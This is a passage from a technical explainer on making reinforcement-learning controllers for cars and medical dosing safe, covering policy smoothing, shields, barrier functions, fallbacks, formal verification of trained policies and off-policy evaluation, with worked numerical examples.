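The controller can delay an emergency response if μ is too high. Suppose μ stays at 0.9 when a pedestrian steps out and the core selects braking at every step. At ten decisions a second, there is a 35% chance that the car has not braked after one second. A well-trained controller should lower μ in an emergency, but nothing guarantees that it will in a situation unlike those in training.

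### Training the network to respond smoothly

Another approach is to make the policy itself less sensitive to small changes in its inputs. A function f has a Lipschitz bound K if, for any two inputs x₁ and x₂,

distance between f(x₁) and f(x₂) ≤ K × distance between x₁ and x₂

Suppose a network's braking output can change by at most 0.5 m/s² for each metre that a pedestrian moves. A 20 cm error in measuring the pedestrian's position then changes the braking by no more than 0.1 m/s². But the same limit means that if the pedestrian steps half a metre from the kerb into the road, and nothing else in the input changes, the braking can change by only 0.25 m/s².

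In *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, Kwak and Hwang (2026) explain that no single bound suits every part of the input space, so a global bound can rule out the best policy. A local bound can be looser near the kerb than on an empty road. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) also warns that smoothing a policy across all states limits the behaviours it can represent.

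A Lipschitz bound on estimated values does not prevent jumps in a system's decisions when it picks from a list, such as the 25 dose combinations for sepsis. Even if the values change very little between two blood pressure readings, a different dose may have the highest value at the second.

Some networks enforce a Lipschitz bound through their design. More often, developers add a penalty to the training loss, which encourages smoothness without guaranteeing it. A temporal penalty grows with the difference between the actions for two successive states, and a spatial penalty does the same for two similar states. The developer has to decide what counts as similar. One method generates similar states by adding random noise to the current state, which can create states that never occur. Kwak and Hwang instead treat states as similar if they could have followed the same previous state, so they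 can train on real transitions.

Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a temporal penalty can be enough by itself for smooth control. If two states can both lead to the same next state, the penalty pulls both states' actions towards the next state's action, and so towards each other. The paper proves that the average squared difference between the two actions is at most twice the average temporal penalty. This helps against sensor noise only if similar states often lead to the same next states.

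The CATS method raises the penalty for jerky actions steadily from zero so that the policy can learn the task before it has to act smoothly. In one simulated walking task, the average score was 3,656 without smoothing, 2,572 with the full penalty from the start and 4,251 with CATS. Across five tasks and two learning algorithms, CATS reduced a measure of rapid action changes by 63% on average.

Ahn and colleagues also tested policies on a real robot arm that had to stay close to a target for one second. Smoothing improved the arm's success rate, but it still did worse than in simulation. Without smoothing, policies stayed within 5 cm of the target in 88.5% of simulated attempts on average, but the best of them did so in only 2.8% of attempts on the real arm. With CATS, the figures were 100% and 16.7%. Within 10 cm, the real arm succeeded 8.3% of the time without smoothing and 72.2% with it.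 The researchers tested only one policy per method on the arm, so these results do not show how much performance would vary between training runs.

Another method prevents switching by committing to each action for several steps. In *Implicit Action Chunking for Smooth Continuous Control*, Liang, Pei and colleagues (2026) either hold an action for three steps or fade it to two thirds and then one third of its original strength. They also train the value estimates over the same three steps, so the estimates better match what the system does. They report a 100% success rate in simulated overtaking.

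In a car that decides ten times a second, holding each action for three steps can add 0.2 seconds to an emergency response, or 2.8 metres at 50 km/h. Fading the action over those steps could be worse for braking. If maximum braking is 6 m/s², the average over three steps is 4 m/s², which lengthens the stopping distance at that speed from 16 to 24 metres. However, the method lets a separate safety check override the action at any step.

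### How a shield checks an action

A shield checks each proposed action and replaces it if it would break a safety rule. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, explain that classical shields start from a simplified model of the environment, which includes only what matters for safety. From this model, a program can work out the safe actions in advance:

1. Mark every state that breaks the rule.
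2. Mark every state in which all the available actions could lead to a marked state.
3. Repeat the second step until there are no new states to mark.

Each unmarked state has at least one action that is certain to lead to another unmarked state. If the system starts in an unmarked state and the shield allows only such actions, the system never breaks the rule, whatever actions the policy proposes.

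For a simple braking problem, a formula can replace the list of states. Suppose a car at 50 km/h is 20 metres from a stationary obstacle and its policy keeps selecting coasting. At each step, the shield checks whether the car could coast for another tenth of a second and still stop in time by braking at 6 m/s². The car passes the first two checks but fails the third, at 17.2 metres, so the shield replaces coasting with full braking, which would stop the car 1.1 metres before the obstacle.

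This guarantee depends on the model being accurate. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it hits the obstacle at 27 km/h. Sensor delay causes a similar problem. If the distance reading is 0.2 seconds old, the car is 2.8 metres closer than the shield assumes, but there are only 1.1 metres to spare.

The shield can also create an oscillation. After half a second of full braking, the car is slow enough for another tenth of a second of coasting to pass the check. If the policy still selects coasting, the shield releases the brakes and then applies them again. To prevent this, an engineer can make the shield keep braking until the margin is larger, but this makes interventions longer.

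A more pessimistic model protects against more dangers but blocks more useful actions. A car that must allow for any pedestrian stepping out at any moment may be unable to drive past a busy pavement. Goodall and Belardinelli consider classical shields practical only for known environments or simple safety rules.

### A shield for insulin

In medicine, the shield has to account for earlier treatment that is still taking effect. In the earlier insulin example, each unit lowered glucose by 2 mmol/L over four hours, and the controller gave 3, 2.25 and 0.94 units. A shield that blocked insulin only when the current reading was below 3.9 mmol/L would not have helped, because glucose was still 9.9 mmol/L when the controller gave the last dose.

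A better shield would predict the lowest glucose level that the proposed dose, together with the insulin already given, could produce. It would allow the first dose, cut the second from 2.25 to 2.05 units and block the third. Glucose would then level off at 3.9 instead of falling to 1.6.

But if each unit lowers this patient's glucose by 2.5 mmol/L and the shield's calculation uses 2, glucose still falls to about 1.8 mmol/L. Using 3 mmol/L per unit for everyone would protect this patient, but patients who respond less strongly would have to wait longer for the insulin they need.

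### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function, h, measures how far the system is from breaking a safety rule. It is positive in the safe region and zero at its edge. An action is acceptable if

h(next state) ≥ (1 − η) × h(current state)

where η is a number between 0 and 1. The margin can therefore shrink by at most a fixed share at each step, so if it starts above zero, it never becomes negative. In continuous time, the condition is dh/dt ≥ −αh for some positive α. If the policy proposes an action that fails this test, the controller uses the closest action that passes.

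In the braking example, h can be the distance to the obstacle minus the car's stopping distance. The table shows the least braking that meets the condition at 50 km/h if h may shrink by at most 10% every tenth of a second.

| Margin | Least braking allowed |
|---|---|
| 14 m | None |
| 10 m | 1.7 m/s² |
| 5 m | 3.8 m/s² |
| 1 m | 5.6 m/s² |

The car slows gradually, which avoids much of the sudden switching at the edge of a simple shield, but it starts braking about 30 metres from the obstacle instead of 17. The method still fails if the car cannot brake as hard as the model assumes, or if someone steps out so close that no available action meets the condition.

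Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Time-Varying State and Control Constraints*, use an older, related idea, a barrier function that adds a steeply rising penalty near the edge of the safe region. They warn that this penalty can change so abruptly between two time steps that training diverges, so their controller also includes a term that directly pushes the vehicle away from the edge. The controller predicts several steps ahead to allow for moving obstacles. They tested it on two real vehicles that had to follow a path without colliding. Their proofs of convergence and stability require a sufficiently smooth model of how the vehicle moves.

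### How much distance should a car keep?

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at the driving technology company Mobileye proposed in 2017, turns rules of careful driving into formulas. The minimum distance behind another car is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

or zero if the result is negative. The following car's speed is vᵣ and the leading car's speed is v_f. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the leading car brakes at its maximum rate, B. The following car accelerates at a for its response time, ρ, and then brakes at b, the least braking that the rule expects of it.

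Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, the response time is 0.5 seconds, and a, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 m/s². The minimum distance is

6.9 + 0.25 + 27.7 − 12.1 ≈ 23 metres

A response time of one second would increase the minimum distance to 34 metres. If the developer assumed that the following car always brakes at 6 m/s² or more, the minimum would fall to 14 metres. The formula is exact, but the result depends heavily on assumptions about tyres, roads and other drivers.

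RSS covers a leading car that brakes hard, but not one that hits a lorry and stops almost instantly, which would require a gap of about 35 metres in this example. In heavy traffic, other drivers may also keep moving into a 23-metre gap, so a car that follows the rule has to slow down repeatedly. A policy that always closes the gap as soon as the rule allows would alternate between accelerating and braking.

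### Using a shield during training

A developer can apply a shield only after training, or during training as well. A shield added only after training can put the car into situations that the policy did not encounter in training. The policy may also keep proposing the same forbidden action, so that the shield makes most of the decisions. Using the shield during training lets the policy adapt to it and can prevent many accidents during that period.

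When a shield overrides the policy during training, designers must choose whether to credit the result to the action the policy proposed or the one the shield carried out. Suppose the policy proposes accelerating towards an obstacle, the shield brakes instead, and the car stays safe. If acceleration gets the credit, the policy learns that proposing it there is harmless, so it comes to depend on the shield and could be dangerous if the shield fails. Goodall and Belardinelli note that an earlier method, Recovery RL, credits the proposed action as if the system had carried it out. They argue that this does not stop the policy from proposing unsafe actions with high rewards.

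### RECREG

RECREG, which Goodall and Belardinelli released in October 2026, trains a task policy to maximise reward and, at the same time, a backup policy to minimise the probability of ever breaking the safety rule. The rule can depend on earlier events. In one test, a submarine had to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver.

Whenever the task policy proposes an action, the program estimates the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy. If the risk is below the limit for that step, the system takes the action. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action, and training gives the rejected one a value of zero.

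The per-step limits must add up to no more than the overall limit. With an overall limit of 5% and 400 steps, for example, each step could have a limit of 0.0125%. If the risk estimates are correct and the backup policy meets the overall limit from every starting state, the system meets it too. This holds for any task policy, including one that oscillates or has barely begun to learn.

RECREG can calculate the risk in three ways. The exact version already knows the probability of every outcome, the model-based version estimates these probabilities from experience, and the model-free version learns the risk directly. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the task policy's values converge in all three, under these main conditions:

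- The problem is small enough for a table.
- Rewards are bounded and never negative, and the discount factor is below 1.
- The step sizes shrink as they must for ordinary Q-learning.
- The program keeps trying every action in every state forever.
- The starting states and the risk limits meet the requirements for the safety guarantee.
- Any action that is too risky reveals its danger within a fixed number of steps.

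Having to keep trying every action is a problem for a method designed to block dangerous ones. Unless the program already knows the probabilities, it has to learn which actions are dangerous, and early mistakes can let unsafe actions through. Such mistakes may be acceptable in a simulator but not with patients. The last condition is reasonable for a car about to crash, but kidney damage may take days to appear.

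The model-based version also needs a great deal of data for its guarantee. The sepsis model has 716 states and 25 actions. If danger always appears within five steps and the risk estimates may be off by one percentage point, then by the formula in the proof, about 250 million trials of each action in each state would be enough for 99% confidence in the estimated probabilities. This worst-case figure is probably far more than necessary, but the model comes from the records of only about 17,000 patients.

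Goodall and Belardinelli tested the model-based and model-free versions on nine small tasks, with ten training runs for each. They say that both versions met the safety target in almost all cases, but in their tables each version's average fell below the target in four of the nine tasks. Some of the shortfalls were small. The largest was in a simplified version of Pac-Man, where the target was to avoid breaking the rule in 99% of episodes.

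| Method | Episodes without a violation | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 39.6% | 0.99 |
| RECREG, model-free | 89.4% | 0.91 |
| RECREG, model-based | 98.4% | 0.06 |
| RECREG, exact | 99.7% | 0.995 |

The exact version was safe and successful, so the poorer results of the other two probably come from errors in what they learned about the environment. The model-based version came close to the safety target but earned almost no reward.

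A version with neural networks can handle camera images but loses the formal guarantee. In a simulated driving task with hazards on the ground, it cut the violation rate from 8.4% to 0.4%, but the average score fell from 17.4 to 7.6. Its risk limit was 1% per step, which adds up to 1,000% over 1,000 steps and so places no useful bound on the risk for a whole episode.

### Fallbacks in a car

A shield works only if a safe action is available. In a car, that action is usually braking to a stop. One way to make this reliable is to always have a complete stopping plan ready. Before starting a manoeuvre, the software checks that the manoeuvre can still end in a safe stop. If a later check fails or does not finish in time, the car carries out the last stopping plan that passed.

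The fallback has to keep working after other parts have failed. A car that slows gently from 100 km/h at 2 m/s² needs 14 seconds and 193 metres to stop. Throughout that time it needs brakes, steering and enough sensor information to avoid other vehicles. If the fallback relies on the same camera or computer as the learned policy, one fault can disable both.

A system that can ask a person to take over still needs an automatic fallback, which some vehicle rules also require. If a driver needs ten seconds to understand the situation, a car at 100 km/h travels 278 metres in that time. A remote operator may take longer, especially when many cars request help at once, as they did during the San Francisco power cut.

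When a self-driving car has to stop, pulling onto the hard shoulder is usually safer than stopping in a motorway lane, but it requires a lane change, which may be impossible if the sensors have failed. The San Francisco cars were not in immediate danger when they stopped, but some of them blocked emergency services, so a good fallback also needs a way to move the car again. The car's uncertainty should stay below a set limit for several seconds before it moves, because otherwise it may stop and start repeatedly.

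### Fallbacks in medicine

Many treatments have no safe fallback comparable to parking a car. Withholding a drug is also an action, and the patient's condition continues to change. If a vasopressor pump stops when the software fails, little of the drug may remain in the patient's blood by the time a nurse arrives ten minutes later.

Holding the last dose is usually safer for a few minutes, but that dose may be the problem. If the policy was alternating between 0 and 0.786 mcg/kg/min, the fallback would hold whichever dose the policy chose last. Returning to a dose a clinician approved earlier avoids this, but the approval may be hours old, and the sudden change in dose could be dangerous.

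A safer fallback would be a separate, simpler controller. It could start from the patient's recent dose, adjust it gradually to keep blood pressure within a range the clinician sets, and sound an alarm. It might not find the best dose, but it would only need to keep the patient stable until someone arrived. It would still depend on the blood pressure sensor, so a sensor failure would need a different response.

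For insulin, the fallback can be a preset background rate. Stopping insulin completely may be right when glucose is low, but several hours without it can cause a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood of someone with type 1 diabetes. The preset rate may also be wrong if the patient is ill or has just eaten.

A correct fallback can still fail if it starts too late. In the earlier insulin example, glucose fell to a dangerous level after the controller had stopped giving insulin. The patient then needs sugar, which an insulin pump cannot supply. The alarm therefore has to respond to the predicted glucose level, while there is still time for the patient to eat or a nurse to give glucose. Whoever takes over also needs to know how much insulin is still active, or they may repeat the controller's mistake.

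## Can a trained policy be proved safe before use?

Developers can prove before use that a trained policy will never cause a certain kind of harm, or calculate how likely that harm is. The mathematics is similar to that behind shields, which correct a policy's decisions while the system runs. Developers need a frozen policy, a mathematical model of the patient or the traffic, and an exact definition of what counts as unsafe. The proof covers every situation in the model, including those that were never tested. It applies only to the policy checked, so a retrained policy needs a new proof.

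### From a policy to a Markov chain

Once the developer fixes the policy, each state of a Markov decision process has only one action, and so only one set of probabilities for the next state. The process is then a Markov chain, and probabilistic model checking calculates the probability that the chain ever reaches a particular state, such as death.

Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, gives a small example. One treatment leads to survival with probability 0.3 and to an intermediate condition with probability 0.7. Another leads to the intermediate condition with probability 0.4 and to death with probability 0.6. Patients in the intermediate condition survive with probability 0.8. The chances of survival are therefore

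first treatment: 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86

second treatment: 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32

If patients can return to the same state, the program solves an equation. Suppose that at each step a patient stays in the same state with probability 0.5, survives with probability 0.4 and dies with probability 0.1. The survival probability p satisfies p = 0.5p + 0.4, so p is 0.8. A larger model has one such equation for each state. The calculation doesn't simulate individual patients, so the answer has no sampling error. A model checker can also find the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy could achieve.

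### Checking a sepsis policy

The tool COOL-MC builds the Markov chain for a trained policy and passes it to the model checker Storm. Gross applied COOL-MC to ICU-Sepsis, a model that Choudhary and colleagues built from the records of about 17,000 patients. An extra starting state leads to the clinical states in the proportions seen at admission, which brings the total to 717.

Gross first calculated what any policy could achieve in this model. Here, "severe organ failure" means a state in the top quarter for SOFA, a standard score of organ failure. "Low blood pressure" means the bottom quarter for blood pressure, and "high lactate" means the top quarter for lactate, which often builds up when tissues lack oxygen.

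| Outcome | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 0.633 | 0.875 |
| Survival without ever having severe organ failure | 0.299 | 0.467 |
| Severe organ failure and high lactate together | 0.205 | 0.415 |
| Severe organ failure and low blood pressure together | 0.187 | Not reported |
| Severe organ failure at some point | 0.443 | Not reported |
| Low blood pressure at some point | 0.527 | Not reported |
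| Death without ever having severe organ failure | 0.050 | Not reported |
| Death without ever having low blood pressure | 0.053 | Not reported |

In this model, the choice of policy can change survival by 24 percentage points. The other figures are easy to misread because each may come from a different policy. For example, a policy could reduce the number of deaths without organ failure by letting patients develop organ failure before they die. The figures for organ failure and low blood pressure also include patients who already have these problems on admission, which no treatment policy can prevent.

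Gross then trained a network with four layers of 512 neurons. It first learned to copy an optimal policy that Storm had calculated, then practised with PPO for 25,000 episodes while a shield replaced every action that was not optimal. The finished policy was checked without the shield and had a survival probability of 0.8751, the highest possible, which is not surprising after such training.

The check also showed that, under the policy, about 22% of patients survive without ever receiving fluids or vasopressors. The policy gives maximum fluids without vasopressors at some point to 54%, and maximum doses of both to 10%.

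To find out what drove these decisions, Gross removed one input at a time from the network and recalculated survival. Removing the input for fluid given in the previous four hours reduced survival the most. A second test shuffled the values of one input at a time, and the same input had the greatest influence on the chosen action in 93.4% of states. Gross concludes that the policy may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's changing condition. Such a policy could fail if a patient's condition and past doses were related differently than in the model.

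A policy can reasonably use past treatment, since Lu and colleagues found that leaving it out produced harmful policies. Another possible explanation for the result is that the network uses the previous fluid dose as a convenient label for the clinical state. Each state in the model has one fixed set of 47 measurements, so the network only has to recognise which state it is in. Either way, the policy could be unreliable for real patients, whose measurements vary within each state. Its perfect survival score did not reveal this weakness. However, Gross examined only one trained policy, and a policy from another training run might rely on different inputs.

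None of the reported properties concerns sudden dose changes, the hazard that Jia and colleagues studied. COOL-MC handles only policies that depend on the current state, so the previous vasopressor level would have to be added to that state. Five levels and 716 clinical states would give at most 3,580 combinations, which is still a small model. COOL-MC could then calculate the probability that a patient's dose ever drops from the highest level directly to zero.

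### Proving that a system returns to its target

A car's position and speed vary continuously, so its states can't be listed one by one. Engineers can instead prove stability with a Lyapunov function, V, which gives every state a number. V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and under the policy it falls at every step:

V(next state) < V(current state)

Suppose a car is x metres from the centre of its lane and V is x². If the controller reduces the distance to 0.8x at each step, V falls by 36% each time and the car approaches the centre. If the controller overcorrects and moves the car to −1.1x, on the other side of the centre, V rises by 21% and the proof fails. If it moves the car to −0.8x instead, V still falls by 36% and the car eventually settles, although it crosses the centre at every step. The proof therefore rules out swings that grow or continue forever, but allows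 swings that die away.

Most proofs cover only a limited region of states. Engineers look for a value c such that V falls at every state where V is below c, except the target. A system that starts in the region where V is below c can't leave it, because V would have to rise.

A policy can be optimal and still unstable. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) gives an example in which a deviation x doubles at every step unless the controller adds a correction u. Each step costs x² + u². With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy shrinks the deviation to 42% of its size at each step. With a discount factor of 0.2, future costs count for so little that the best policy corrects too weakly, and the deviation grows by 38% per step. The best policy in this example is stable only if the discount factor is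 above 1/3.

A policy can be stable even when an attempt to prove it fails. In the same example, a standard method of building V from the value function works only for discount factors above 0.81. Long and colleagues allow V to rise temporarily as long as its weighted average over several steps falls. Using two steps lowers the limit to 0.62, and using more brings it closer to the true limit of 1/3.

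They applied the method to reinforcement learning policies for two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. The condition held at all 10,000 states they sampled for the pendulum and all 1,000,000 for the pole. This is strong evidence but not a proof, because 10,000 successes are compatible with failure in about 0.03% of states. Their formal proofs cover controllers trained together with a Lyapunov function, for systems with at most six state variables.

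In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) proved a similar result for a vehicle following a circular path. The two state variables are the vehicle's distance from the path and the error in its direction. The vehicle is a metre long and travels at 2 m/s, and its controller has 177 parameters. Training began by copying a conventional controller and then penalised increases in V, so this is not a reinforcement learning result. With the type of network they favoured for V, the proof covered on average 38% of the region they trained on.

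The proof excludes a small zone around the target, where V changes too little for the calculation to be reliable. It can show that the vehicle gets close to the path, but not that it settles exactly on it. Small steering oscillations could continue inside that zone.

### Proving that a car cannot enter a forbidden region

Reachability analysis calculates every state a system could reach. Suppose a car is between 20 and 21 metres behind another and closing the gap at 4 to 5 m/s. A tenth of a second later, if neither car changes speed, the gap is between 19.5 and 20.6 metres. The analysis repeats this calculation with the policy's actions, including the moments between decisions. If none of the ranges includes a collision, the policy is safe for the steps calculated. If every range at one step lies inside those of the step before, the system will stay within those ranges, so the policy is safe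 indefinitely.

The ranges usually include some impossible states. In this example, they allow a gap of 19.5 metres at a closing speed of 4 m/s, but only a car closing at 5 m/s could have got that near. These errors can accumulate until the calculated ranges include a collision that could never happen. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) notes that this problem was common in early methods.

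*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) combined this analysis with automatic repair. Its controllers divide the possible states into cells and choose one action for each cell, which makes the calculation easier. When the analysis finds a possible collision, the program works backwards to find an earlier action that would have avoided it, and changes the controller only in the cells concerned. Changing only the last action before the collision may not be enough, because the car may already be going too fast to stop.

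The researchers tested the method on five learned cruise-control policies. The state had two variables, the distance to the car ahead and the difference in speed. After repair, all five policies were proved never to hit the car ahead when starting from about 96% of the states in which braking could still prevent a collision. Checking and repairing a policy took about 19 seconds on average. For comparison, the researchers trained the original policies for another 200,000 steps with a method designed to improve safety. After this training, none of the policies avoided every collision in tests, and some earned much less reward than before.

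In another task, a simulated car showed no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 test runs, but the analysis found a possible violation after three steps. Repairing 39 cells was enough to prove the policy safe. Kresse and colleagues could not tell whether the original danger was real or came from impossible states in the calculation. The test runs do not settle the question, because a policy that fails in 0.3% of runs has about a 5% chance of passing all 1,000.

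### What happens if a measurement is slightly wrong?

A neural network verifier checks whether a statement holds for every input in a given range. It could prove, for example, that a dosing policy recommends the same dose for every blood pressure from 60 to 64 mmHg when the other measurements stay the same. A small sensor error that kept the reading within that range could not change the recommended dose.

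The simplest method calculates the possible range of each neuron's output, layer by layer. This is fast, but the calculated ranges can be much too wide. If two neurons each output a value between 1 and 2, the method gives a range of −1 to 1 for their difference, even if the two outputs are always equal.

An exact check has to consider how the neurons behave together. A common type of neuron, ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so it is either on or off. A network with 192 such neurons has up to 6 × 10⁵⁷ combinations. Verifiers avoid checking most of them by showing that many neurons cannot switch between on and off within the chosen range. Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. Eight teams took part in 2025, with 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks (Kaulen, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

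A policy that picks doses from a list has to switch between them at some reading, so no verifier can prove that small errors never change the dose. A more useful requirement would be that an error of up to 2 mmHg never moves the dose by more than one level. This would still allow the dose to oscillate between neighbouring levels, but it would prevent such errors from causing a jump from zero to the maximum.

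### A proof for an antibiotic

A network verifier does not cover a dose's effect on the patient. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) adds this effect for vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its blood level gets too high. Every 12 hours, a network with 192 neurons in its two hidden layers chooses a dose based on the drug level, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The network learned by copying a dosing rule in simulated patients, so this is supervised rather than reinforcement learning.

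The proof has two parts. First, a verifier checks that for every permitted input,

current level + highest level the new dose could add ≤ toxic limit

A proof in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, then shows that this is enough for any number of doses. The doses are far enough apart that the level from earlier doses is falling when the next one is given. Each decision therefore starts from a level below the limit, and the same argument applies again.

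The proof does not establish whether the treatment works. A network that gave almost no vancomycin could pass, and Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well theirs treats infections. Rocq also accepts the verifier's result without checking it, so a bug in the verifier could invalidate the proof. The most obvious gap is the model's assumption that patients swallow the drug. Doctors give vancomycin intravenously for severe infections because the gut absorbs very little of it.

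### How large a system can these methods handle?

Recent proofs cover small systems. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition with 12 benchmarks, one of which is cruise control. In that benchmark, the car ahead slows down, and the competing programs have to determine whether the following car keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds. The cars start 79 to 100 metres apart, and each car's starting speed varies by only 0.2 m/s.

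| Study | System | Size of the state | Controller | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross | Sepsis treatment | 717 separate states | Four layers of 512 neurons | Probability of survival and other outcomes |
| Sirman and colleagues | Vancomycin dosing | Five inputs | 192 hidden neurons | Drug level never exceeds the limit |
| Ledesma Martin and Pauli | Following a path | Two variables | 177 parameters | Vehicle returns close to the path |
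| Kresse and colleagues | Cruise control | Two variables | Logic circuit | No collision at any time |
| Manzanas Lopez and colleagues | Cruise control | Six variables | Five layers of 20 neurons | Safe distance for five seconds |

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues say that current methods can't yet handle the very large networks used in many real applications. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the next round of the competition, which also had 12 benchmarks. A policy that drives from camera images is far more complex than the systems in the table. Developers can still use a proof for a smaller part of a self-driving car, such as a simple controller that takes over in an emergency.

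### What if the model is wrong?

The main objection to these proofs is that they apply to a model built on estimates and assumptions. The cruise-control proof by Kresse and colleagues holds for all future time, but it assumes that the car ahead never changes speed. Uber's software in Tempe did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. A proof with the same omission could have been mathematically correct and still not have covered the situation in which Elaine Herzberg died.

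Medical models are also limited by their data. The sepsis model has 17,900 combinations of clinical state and action, slightly more than the number of patients in the records. Each patient contributes several decisions, but doctors rarely chose some of the actions. Gross also notes that the records date from 2001 to 2012 and may not reflect current treatment. The survival probability of 0.8751 is exact for the model, but that precision is not evidence that it is accurate for patients.

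One reply is to replace each estimated probability with a range and prove the result for the worst case. In the small example, suppose the 0.8 chance of surviving the intermediate condition was estimated from 50 patients. A 95% range would be roughly 0.69 to 0.91, so the chance of survival would be between 0.78 and 0.94 with the first treatment and between 0.28 and 0.36 with the second. The first treatment is better throughout the range.

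With more steps, the uncertainty range can become too wide to be useful. If a patient's chance of surviving each four-hour step is between 0.98 and 1, the chance of surviving 18 steps, or three days, is between 0.70 and 1. Such ranges cover only errors from having too few patients. They do not account for the errors that arise if the model leaves out something important, such as past treatment, or if a drug looks harmful because doctors gave it mainly to the sickest patients.

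*Glycemic Safety Tube* (Singh and Basu, 2026) presents an insulin controller that does not need an accurate model of each patient. The controller, which does not use reinforcement learning, is guaranteed to keep glucose within set limits as long as meals and estimation errors stay within stated bounds. The guarantee does not cover larger meals, and raising the meal bound makes it harder to achieve because the pump can deliver only so much insulin and cannot take any back.

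Developers can also leave a margin for error. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield for insulin policies that predicts glucose levels and applies stricter limits than the clinical ones of 70 and 180 mg/dL (3.9 and 10 mmol/L). If predictions can be wrong by 20 mg/dL, the shield could require a predicted level between 90 and 160. But if exercise makes a prediction 30 mg/dL too high, a predicted 90 would mean an actual level of 60. A margin of 55 mg/dL would cover that error but leave 125 as the only acceptable prediction.

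A third option is to check the model's assumptions during use and switch to a fallback when they fail. A hospital could measure the vancomycin level before each dose and compare it with the prediction. Suppose the toxic limit is 40 units, the current level is 30, and the model predicts that the next dose will add at most 10. If the drug spreads through a volume 20% smaller than the model assumes, the dose could add 12.5 and raise the level to 42.5, which the proof had ruled out. An unexpectedly high reading after an earlier dose could reveal the error before this dose is given.

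On the road, a safety system may get less warning that its assumptions are failing. *SanDRA* (2025), a system that checks driving decisions proposed by a large language model, guarantees that the car will not collide as long as other road users follow the assumed traffic rules and movement models. It also calculates a backup plan that leads to a safe state. A monitor can detect that another driver has run a red light only after it happens, and by then the backup plan may no longer work.

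In sepsis, a monitor could check within minutes whether blood pressure responded to a vasopressor as predicted. Checking the predicted chance of survival would take much longer, because the prediction covers deaths up to 90 days later. By the time enough patients had died to show that the prediction was wrong, the policy would already have treated many others.

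## What can past data, simulation and trial use show?

A proof is only as reliable as its model of the patient or the traffic, so developers also look for other evidence. They can compare a policy with records of past decisions, test it in a simulator, or try it under supervision. Even when all of these go well, it can take a very long time to show that a harm is rare enough.

### Judging a policy by other people's decisions

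Off-policy evaluation uses records of one policy's decisions to estimate how another would perform. The standard method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to act as the new policy would have. The weight of patient i is

wᵢ = product over all steps t of π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

where π_new and π_old are the probabilities that the new policy and the doctors choose the recorded action aₜ in the recorded state sₜ. If Gᵢ is the patient's total reward and there are n patients, the estimated value of the new policy is

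V̂ = (1/n) × Σ wᵢGᵢ

Suppose doctors give a certain dose 40% of the time and the new policy would give it 50% of the time. The ratio is 1.25, which is harmless for a single decision. But a patient with this ratio at each of 20 steps has a weight of 1.25²⁰, or about 87. A patient with a ratio of 0.8 at every step has a weight of about 0.01, so the first patient counts as much as about 7,500 patients like the second.

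A policy that never chooses at random is also hard to evaluate from past data, because a patient's weight drops to zero as soon as the doctor departs from the policy. If doctors agree with it 80% of the time, they would agree at all 18 four-hourly decisions over three days in only 1.8% of patients, or about 300 of the 17,000 whose records were used to build the ICU-Sepsis model. With 50% agreement, probably no patients would be left.

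Hospital records also don't show how likely doctors were to choose each treatment, so developers have to estimate these probabilities. If the true probability is 0.5 at each of 20 steps and the estimate is 0.45, the weight given to that patient's record is about eight times too large.

The effective sample size shows how much information remains after weighting:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

If all the weights are equal, the effective sample size is the number of patients. If one of 100 patients has a weight of 87 and the rest have a weight of 1, it is 4.5. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients keeps the estimate within the range of observed outcomes, but that one patient would still account for 47% of the total weight.

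Doubly robust estimators combine importance sampling with a model that predicts outcomes. They start from the model's prediction and add a weighted average of its errors. Suppose doctors gave dose A to a random half of patients, 80% of those patients survived, and the new policy would always give A. The model wrongly predicts that 70% survive with A. Each patient who received A has a weight of 2 and the others have a weight of 0, so the estimate is

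0.70 + 0.5 × 2 × (0.80 − 0.70) = 0.80

which is correct. If the model is right but the developer wrongly believes that doctors gave A to only a quarter of patients, the weight is 4, but there is no error to correct and the estimate is still 0.80. If both are wrong, the estimate is 0.90.

*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) recommends reporting several estimators along with the effective sample size, but warns that estimators can agree because they share assumptions. All of them can be wrong if doctors based their choices on something the records leave out, such as how ill a patient looked.

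A policy's high estimated value is weak evidence that its decisions are stable, since sepsis policies with similar values recommended different doses. The effective sample size may be a better indicator. If a policy jumps between doses where doctors would taper, few patients' records match its decisions, so the effective sample size falls sharply.

### Accepting a new policy only if its lower bound is high enough

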